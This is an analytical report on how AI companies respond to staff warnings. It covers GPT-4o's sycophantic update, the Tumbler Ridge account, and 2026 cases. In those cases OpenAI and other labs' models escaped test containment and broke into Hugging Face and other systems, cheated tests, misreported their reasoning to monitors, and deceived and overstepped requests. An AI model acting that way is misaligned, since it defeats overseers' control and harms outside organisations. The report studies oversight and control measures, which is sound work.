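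OpenAI admits the mistake, so the remaining doubt is how much of a warning the testers gave. "Slightly off" doesn't name a harm, so it barely counts as a warning as this report uses the term, and nobody could have estimated a probability from it. OpenAI wrote a week after the launch that, looking back, the testers were hinting at something important, but hindsight may have made the hint seem stronger than it was.

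But the favourable data were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped to make the model too agreeable. The A/B test then measured whether users liked the result. A flattering model would pass such a test at least as easily as a good one, so passing it did little to show that the testers were wrong. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not yet made their work part of the launch process.

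With little effort, the company could have asked the testers what felt off and given them a few more days to find out. But it could undo this launch within days, so launching and watching closely was less reckless than it would be for a hazard that nobody could withdraw.

### The account flagged in June 2025

In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees reportedly asked managers to act on a dangerous user, the managers refused, and many people died. The case is a poor guide to how companies treat foresight findings because it concerned a user rather than a new hazard in a model.

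In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had suspended the account, but the messages did not meet its standard for calling the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

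Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Sam Altman later apologised to the town for OpenAI not alerting the police.

The lawsuits allege more than the Journal reported. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and that people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigations team judged the messages "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. The September complaints add that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled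 the investigators, and that Altman approved this. One complaint makes that claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.

OpenAI denies much of this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and that politics and public relations played no part. The denials that Bond and Claims Journal quote address who made the decision and why, but not whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

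More evidence should become public soon. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried to keep sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the court will publish them on 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives. OpenAI is also fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

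To avoid hindsight bias, anyone reading the conversations should judge the June 2025 decision only by what the reviewers could have read by then, which excludes everything on the second account.

They would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed, which neither The Decoder nor Bond reports. Suppose that calling the police would prevent such an attack one time in four, and that the attack is 10,000 times as bad as a police visit to an innocent user. The action threshold is then 1 / (0.25 × 10,000), or one in 2,500. If one in 1,000 similar accounts belonged to a future killer, OpenAI should have reported all 1,000. If it was one in 10,000, reporting them all would have done four times as much harm as good, and the company would have needed a better way to tell them apart. People will disagree about how much worse the attack is than a needless visit, but they can't do the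 calculation without the number of accounts.

The word "imminent" in OpenAI's standard is a problem because a company that requires imminence will reject the earliest warnings, which leave the most time to act. The attack came eight months after OpenAI reviewed the messages, so an employee who thought in June that the user was dangerous and a manager who thought the danger was not imminent could both have been right. OpenAI presumably requires imminence to protect privacy, since most people who write about violence never commit any.

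OpenAI responded by closing the account, but she opened another, and the reviewers could no longer see what she was writing. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

### The emails about monitoring

Some months before OpenAI's models broke into the systems of other organisations in the summer of 2026, two employees emailed top executives saying that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They thought this left the company unable to judge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say that the company added no safeguards. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned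 it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) revealed the emails in late September.

The Times did not name the employees. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, says staff attribute many everyday security decisions to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. The staff say Altman was not closely involved.

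Later, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see everything they could do, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. By the end of September the Times had counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into an organisation or tried to.

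OpenAI disputes that it ignores warnings. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that the company takes every security concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting concerns, and has slowed some of its development. He conceded that it needs to improve faster. The employees say that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that each time the company either ignored them or acted too slowly.

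Outsiders had similar trouble. In July researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey at first disparaged the lengths they had gone to, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle, an analyst at a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. His report made no progress in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. On Dahl's account, both warnings should have been persuasive because they described a specific flaw. Wardle's experience fits the rival account better, since the same report succeeded once it went to people who knew him.

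The executives told the two employees that the schedule mattered more, which is the clearest reason given in any of these cases. In the part of the exchange that the Times described, they did not say that the monitoring was good enough. That looks like a problem of incentives rather than disbelief, although the newspaper's summary may leave out other reasons the executives gave.

It is less clear that heeding the emails would have prevented the break-ins. The public doesn't know whether the employees predicted that a model would escape from a test or only said that the company wouldn't notice if something went wrong. Better monitoring in the spring also might have shortened the attack on Hugging Face without preventing it. In a later incident, on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers saw it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*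 (2026), but the model had already reached the internet by then.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also got out of tests, so the problem is not limited to the company that received these emails. But OpenAI has the most known cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, blames OpenAI's poor security and sloppy training, though he adds that the other companies are not much better.

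### What staff feared in November 2026

The most recent warning is about unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest of these models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

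They gave two main reasons. Reinforcement learning may teach a more capable model to pass tests by cheating, including by getting around its safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning than earlier ones did, and sometimes give a misleading account of it, so the people monitoring them can't rely on what they read. Some of the employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others think companies should stop training new models altogether. There is also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

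The decision belongs to the executives. Some employees fear that executives will put profits first, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. In reply to Mills, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. As Mills reports them, neither company's reply contradicts what the employees said about the models.

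Since Mills's sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how senior they are or how many of their colleagues agree. There is some evidence that the worry is common. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. However, someone could sign a petition about the pace of AI without thinking that a particular model is too dangerous to release.

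As of early December, nobody knows whether these fears will prove right. That makes the case valuable, because people can judge the executives' choice by what is known now. The four questions from the section on hindsight already have partial answers. The executives have test results showing that the models are hard to control. They can delay a release, keep the models internal, or stop training new ones. They have not published how likely they or their staff think serious harm is, so an outsider can't say whether the danger is above the threshold for any of those measures.

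The measures also prevent different harms. Keeping a model internal stops criminals from using it but does little about a model that breaks out of a test. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. An executive who accepted the warning and kept the model internal might therefore prevent only a small part of the harm that worries her staff.

If the companies want a fair judgment later, they should record their staff's estimates and the reasons for their own decisions now. Otherwise, if no harm follows, the outcome will be hard to interpret, whether they hold the models back or release them with new safeguards.

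### What prompted the pauses

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, and the timing gives some idea of what makes a company act. On 7 August it slowed work on its Astra model, and the reason it gave was its assessment of the model. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra later became the first model that OpenAI put at that level.

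On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and, separately, the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. It does not say whether either would have been enough alone. The measures it describes include more secure research environments and more monitoring. These are close to what the two employees had requested by email months earlier, so the company seems to have accepted much of their request only after an incident.

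The next pause followed an incident more directly. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the restrictions on a training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The company described the incident as less serious than the earlier ones and said it would not restart the training run involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had also failed.

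During that pause, OpenAI made the decision that looks most like a heeded staff warning. On 28 September it said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people asked of it without checking back.

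This shows that staff can stop a release because of a model's behaviour, and not only because of what it could help criminals do. But OpenAI announced the decision eight days after an escape, in the middle of a pause, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Everyone involved had new reasons to take the researchers seriously, and releasing the model that week would have been embarrassing. The same researchers with the same results might have found it harder to stop a release in the spring.

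Anthropic's delay is the hardest to classify. Its spokesperson said the purpose was better security but, in Mills's account, did not say which model was delayed, for how long or what prompted the decision. A review that Anthropic carried out in July and August may have prompted it. The review checked more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the setup of some training environments and paused non-essential training. If the delay was part of that effort, incidents prompted it, but if it came earlier, staff may have persuaded executives by argument alone, which would make it the most encouraging case.

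One of OpenAI's responses followed from an assessment of a model, one from an assessment together with an incident, and one from an incident. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came from staff concerns soon after an incident. None of them clearly came from a foresight finding. This fits Dahl's view, but the public record would look the same if companies often acted on foresight findings and never announced it.

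### Matching the cases to the explanations

Several of the explanations from government and industry fit these cases, but in each one some important evidence is missing.

| Case | Explanation with the most support | Missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Discounting. Favourable user data outweighed a vague concern | What the testers wrote and how strongly they felt |
| Tumbler Ridge account, 2025 | A strict standard for calling the police. Bureaucratic politics, if the lawsuits are right | Who decided, what the messages said, and how many similar accounts staff reviewed |
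| Emails about monitoring, 2026 | Incentives. The release date came first | The emails and the executives' full reply |
| Fears about unreleased models, 2026 | Perhaps incentives and competition, but it is too early to tell | What the executives decide and what happens afterwards |

The explanations may also overlap. Deadlines usually matter because of competitors, so the executives who answered the emails may have been making the argument about rivals without saying so. In the GPT-4o case, an ambitious launch schedule could have made the user data look more convincing than they were, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence of this.

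The cry-wolf effect is missing from the table. Nobody involved in these cases has said that earlier false alarms made them less willing to listen. The effect could easily have played a part in the Tumbler Ridge decision, since the reviewers must have read many violent messages from people who never hurt anyone. But an investigator would need to know about those earlier false alarms to show that it did, and they rarely become public when they happen inside a company.

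### Why the public record is lopsided

The whole record has the same problem because journalists and lawyers, like government inquiries, usually start from a harm and work back to the warnings about it. They rarely find warnings that managers heeded or warnings about harms that never happened.

Even a fairly responsive company could look terrible as a result. Suppose a company's staff give 100 warnings, of which 20 are accurate. Its leaders heed 12 of the accurate warnings and ignore 8, and the 8 harms occur. If the public learns of half the ignored accurate warnings but only one in 50 of the rest, it will learn of 4 ignored accurate warnings and roughly 2 others. Ignored accurate warnings are 8% of the total but about two thirds of the public cases. The leaders heeded 60% of the accurate warnings, but someone who counted only the accurate warnings that became public would conclude that they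 heeded about 6%.

The real proportions could be better or worse than these. We can't infer from the four cases how often AI companies ignore good warnings, however bad each one looks. But one documented case in which a release date took priority over monitoring is enough to show that this can happen at a leading company with a published safety framework.

A second bias concerns which companies appear. Three of the four cases are about OpenAI alone, and the fourth is partly about it. OpenAI may handle warnings worse than its rivals do. It may also have more former employees willing to talk, more lawsuits that force it to produce documents, or more reporters covering it. OpenAI published the GPT-4o account itself, and that case might be missing here if it had not admitted the mistake. The absence of similar stories about Google or Meta is only weak evidence that their executives listen to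 warnings.

Conditions inside a company also affect how many warnings there are to count. Korbak and colleagues write that until their dismissal, OpenAI's safety staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. If so, staff must have discussed and settled many concerns that left no public trace. This doesn't contradict the Times, because executives can let people speak freely and still not act. The three also say that their dismissal has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They are one side of a dispute about why they lost their jobs, and they would naturally see the consequences as serious. But if they are right, future investigators may find fewer warnings at OpenAI and wrongly conclude that there was less to warn about.

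A warning that a company issues in public is an exception, since people find out if it comes to nothing, which is why so many remember GPT-2. The November fears are another, because Mills reported them before anyone knew how they would turn out. To correct the bias properly, someone would have to choose a sample of internal warnings before looking at the outcomes. An outside evaluator with enough access could pick 50 warnings at random from a single year and record for each one whether the harm occurred and what the company did. The sample would give only a rough estimate of how often executives listen, but it would include warnings they heeded and warnings that were wrong.

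## Agreeing the response before the warning arrives

The executives who received the emails about monitoring already had a release date when they had to decide what to do. They could have decided earlier by agreeing on a *trigger*, an observable condition that sets off a stated response. People choose the condition and the response while nothing is at stake, so when a warning comes, they only have to check whether the condition holds.

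### Graduated responses

George and Holl proposed a graduated system, in which readiness rises with the strength of the warning. A leader who gets an ambiguous warning can take several small steps before anything drastic, though she may think she has to choose between drastic action and none. She can collect more information, rehearse the decision she will face if the warning proves right, review her contingency plans, and make herself less vulnerable to surprise.

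The earlier measure costs 1, prevents half of a loss of 100 and is worthwhile above a 2% chance of harm. If another measure costs 20 and prevents all of the loss, it is the better choice only above a 38% chance, because 38% of the extra 50 it saves is the extra 19 it costs. A leader who works this out beforehand has the first measure ready at a 10% chance, when the second would be an over-reaction.

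Agreeing in advance can also change a leader's incentives. Take the executive who bears the full cost of acting, 5, but feels only a fifth of the loss of 100. Her private threshold is 25%, although the threshold that counts everyone's losses is 5%. Suppose she has publicly promised to act, and breaking the promise would do her 4 units of harm through embarrassment and lost trust. Acting is then better for her if 20p + 4 > 5, or p > 5%, which matches the threshold that counts everyone's losses. With a smaller penalty for breaking the promise, her threshold would still be too high, and with a penalty above 5 she would act however small the danger was.

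### Aid that goes out on a forecast

Humanitarian agencies have the best measurements of responses agreed in advance. They usually raise money after a flood or drought, so help can arrive months late. Under *anticipatory action*, they agree on a budget and a forecast threshold beforehand, and release the money when a forecast passes the threshold.

The UN World Food Programme did this in July 2020 along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. A ten-day forecast was the signal for agencies to get ready, and a five-day forecast triggered the release of money. The programme sent 4,500 taka (about $53, enough for two weeks' food) by mobile phone to about 23,000 very poor households, and it arrived about five days before the flood peaked.

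The flood came so fast, and Covid-19 restricted movement so much, that the programme could not pay everyone. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, an evaluation of the payments, therefore compares households that got the money with similar households that did not. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* reports that households with the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and 12% more likely to evacuate family members. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed on cheaper terms.

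The households were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Such differences may explain an odd result in an earlier Bangladeshi evaluation, Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods*. None of the recipients had to sell household goods, compared with 12% of the others, but 97% of recipients lost working time to the flood, compared with 86% of the others. It is hard to see how cash would have caused more people to lose working time.

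These studies also can't separate the benefit of paying early from the benefit of paying at all. Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2025) did so with a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal, which compared cash delivered within days of a flood with the same help delivered months later. Paying quickly improved food security and psychological wellbeing overall. The trial is good evidence for speed but only indirect evidence for automatic triggers, because a quick committee might do as well, though committees that have to raise the money first are rarely quick.

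Earlier payments are also less accurate. In a presentation with the same title as the evaluation, Pople notes a trade-off between acting early and reaching the right people, but does not quantify false triggers. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much they matter. Suppose a dollar does twice as much good just before a flood as in an ordinary month, and one and a half times as much if it comes months after a flood. A dollar paid on a forecast then does 2 units of good if the flood comes and 1 if it doesn't, while a dollar held until after a flood does 1.5. Paying on the forecast is better if the forecast is right more than half the time.

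Cash makes this easier, because a poor family can use it whether or not the river rises. If the agency had spent the money on sandbags, which are useless without a flood, the forecast would have to be right more than 75% of the time. An AI company that delays a model over a hazard that turns out not to exist is closer to the sandbag case, although safeguards it builds during the delay may be useful for the next model.

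### From a test result to a required action

Frontier safety frameworks have the same structure, with a model's capabilities in place of the river level. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is a good one to follow through. A model reaches it if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the path from test to action is as follows:

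1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a level.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, with any observations that affect how to interpret them.
3. The group decides that the model has reached the level, decides that it hasn't, or asks for a deeper study, such as an attempt by outside experts to draw out the capability.
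4. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.
5. The group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

The company acted before it had finished these steps with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it decided that the model might have reached Critical and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI reported that by 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met strict new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to safer systems. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. Under the framework, staff are to start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, so the company acted early partly because it had already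 agreed to do so.

But OpenAI had agreed only half of the response, as if Bangladesh had set a trigger without a budget. In 2025 it had not yet written a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. It set out the safeguards for Astra in the same post that confirmed the model's level. If a company must halt only until it specifies its safeguards, it can end the halt by specifying them, and it will be writing them with a finished model waiting.

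### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had a fuller response ready in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, included filters to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and tighter security to stop people from stealing the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3. But in one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for earlier models but said it could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

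The burden of proof made this decision much easier. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of safeguards. Before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Anthropic had also already built the filters, so it could release the model on time, with the modest drawback that they would sometimes block a legitimate biologist. If it had started building them after the tests, acting on the same evidence would have delayed the release by months, and the executives might have found the evidence less convincing.

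On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This may well be right, but a company that redefines a response a week before using it loses some of the benefit of having agreed it earlier, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or trying to keep to its schedule.

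No one knows whether Opus 4 would have caused harm without the filters. Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain protections at least as strong, so it evidently doesn't regard the filters as a response to a false alarm.

### OpenAI's procedures of November 2026

A review that takes days is too slow to stop a model that is breaking out of a test. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI added triggers that work in minutes. Under its August rules, a likely breach of an important security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

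In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI set out procedures for research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and if monitors detect that a model has gone online anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

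The automatic stop is the closest thing at an AI company to the payments in Bangladesh, since nobody has to be persuaded. It suits this hazard because a false alarm does little harm. If stopping a job for an afternoon does a thousandth as much harm as an escape, and would prevent half the damage, then stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.2%. That threshold is too low to justify a meeting before each stop. Delaying a release is far more expensive, so it makes sense to leave that decision to people.

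A fast response doesn't make up for slow detection. In the escape of 20 September, an automatic stop would have saved the three minutes between the alarm going off and reviewers seeing it, but not the time before the alarm. Cutting off internet access during training deals with slow detection better, because it doesn't depend on detecting anything.

### Getting a new hazard into a framework

These triggers cover only hazards that somebody has already described and decided to watch for, so a new hazard has none. An employee who foresees that the next model could manipulate voters must first persuade executives to add that hazard to the framework, even though the triggers were meant to make persuading them unnecessary.

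OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The table applies them to her finding.

| Criterion | What the risk must involve | Manipulation of voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | A causal path from the model to severe harm | Probably meets it |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly, through experiments on persuasion |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only indirectly, for instance if the winner starts a war |
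| Net new | Harm that people could not cause, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Arguable, since propaganda is old but used to need more staff |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly repair | Arguable, since countries rarely rerun elections |

She would probably lose on severity. OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it dropped the category because the risk did not fit the criteria. It said that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and that it would keep handling them through its rules for users and for the model's behaviour. Dropping the category was a reasonable way to keep the framework focused on catastrophes. But Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework a few months later, so companies can disagree about whether much the same hazard belongs in one.

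Risks that don't meet the criteria can still go into the research categories, and the Safety Advisory Group periodically considers whether there is enough evidence about them to recommend changing the framework. Some already have a listed response, such as starting to track the risk fully if a model could survive and copy itself without human help.

A framework can include a hazard and still set a response that doesn't apply where the hazard appears. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that a model able to get around its isolation and monitoring could damage the company's ability to control every other risk. That is quite close to what happened in 2026. But the framework called for safeguards against such a model when staff used it widely inside the company, and the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Before that summer, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training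 run or test that gave models tools.

Policies written to meet legal requirements give employees another way to raise a warning. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European requirements, covers manipulation, a year after the company stopped tracking persuasion. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must review the framework at least once a year, and that senior managers, including its top lawyer and the heads of safety and security, can propose changes. An employee with a new finding would need one of them to propose a change based on it.

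Anthropic has no comparable list of criteria. Its policy covers "catastrophic risk", meaning the most severe potential harms, and currently names four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that might sabotage their developers or other important users, and one for automated research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

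At Anthropic, the employee could take a quicker route without changing the policy. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain how it chose the risks it assessed. Staff comment on the draft, so she could argue for including manipulation in the next one. If she succeeded, the company would have to write down how serious it thought the risk was, but it would not have agreed to do anything about it. Getting a risk fully tracked at OpenAI is harder but achieves more, because a tracked risk comes with a level and a response.

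Both companies are now moving from lists of triggers towards *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. This could help with new hazards, because anyone arguing that a model is safe must answer every serious objection, including those nobody has listed. A foresight finding would then no longer need its own category. But people can disagree about whether an argument is good enough. Anthropic admits that companies may differ greatly over what makes a risk assessment sound, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the assessments. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI models are so hard to predict. Until someone independent judges the arguments, an executive under pressure might accept a weak one, whereas a failed test would have stopped her.

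### When a rival doesn't follow the same rules

A company can rewrite its own framework, and the argument about competitors gives it a reason to. In 2025, OpenAI said it may lower its requirements for a kind of risk if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level for that risk without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

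OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a careless rival may raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The clause covers both misuse and escapes by OpenAI's own models, but this argument works only for misuse.

The last condition only partly prevents a race to the bottom. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4, and any other company with the same clause could do the same. They would all still have stronger safeguards than the rival, but the rival would have roughly determined how far they dropped. Whether this can happen depends mostly on how strictly OpenAI judges the increase in risk, and it makes that judgment itself.

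Anthropic went further in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said that its safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

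Under the current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

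Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Executives will find it hardest to stop in that situation, which is arguably the most likely one. Since April, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision open until the warning arrives. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's second promise takes effect only if it can confirm that all its rivals are careful. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter when neither company can see what its rivals are doing.

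Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had not done what people expected. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. The best-known defence is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that gives its author's personal views. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It argues that people were therefore mistaken to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied in a LessWrong discussion of the essay that employees had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies, and that the old policy read as unconditional.

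The defender reads the wording correctly, but the critic is probably right about the impression it gave. That impression mattered to anyone who has to give a warning, because it made the penalty for breaking the promise high. In the earlier example, a penalty of 4 for breaking the promise lowered the executive's threshold from 25% to 5%. If she can revise the promise instead, with a penalty of 1, her threshold goes back up to 20%.

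Anthropic has tried to keep going ahead from becoming too easy to justify. If it relies heavily on its rivals' risks to do so, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, and the company must explain its reasoning about competitors. These rules still leave the company to argue its case, without a set finding that would trigger a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said it had no need to pause as long as its safeguards held. The report may have been sound, but Anthropic's models had also got out of tests, so it would have been useful to know beforehand what finding would have made the company stop.

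Companies need to be able to correct a bad rule. Anthropic can currently publish a change on the day it takes effect. It could instead apply stricter rules at once, but delay looser ones by six months and never apply them to a model already in training. Under that policy, the May 2025 change to ASL-3 security would have come too late for Opus 4. A company stuck with a mistaken rule would lose some time to its rivals, so its directors would probably want an exception for emergencies. They could require executives to explain the emergency publicly before using the exception.

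## Reporting channels outside the chain of command

An employee who foresees a hazard that no framework covers has to persuade someone, usually starting with her manager. If the manager doesn't pursue the warning, she can take it to four other places.

| Where she goes | Who receives the warning | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board or its safety committee | Directors | Overrule executives, if the company's rules allow it |
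| An anonymous internal line | Usually a compliance officer, a lawyer or a senior safety manager | Investigate and pass the warning on, but seldom stop a release |
| A regulator | For example, California's Attorney General or the European Commission | Investigate and penalise breaches of the law |
| The public | Journalists, customers, legislators and other researchers | Put pressure on the company, but not give it orders |

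Directors have the most power, but few companies have set up a way for them to use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. One was OpenAI, where a board committee can demand reports from executives and the board can reverse their decisions.

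The person who runs an internal reporting line may also have a stake in how a report is resolved. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic's anonymous reports went to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved training and release decisions. Anthropic promised to send reports about the officer's conduct to the board instead.

### What companies have promised since 2024

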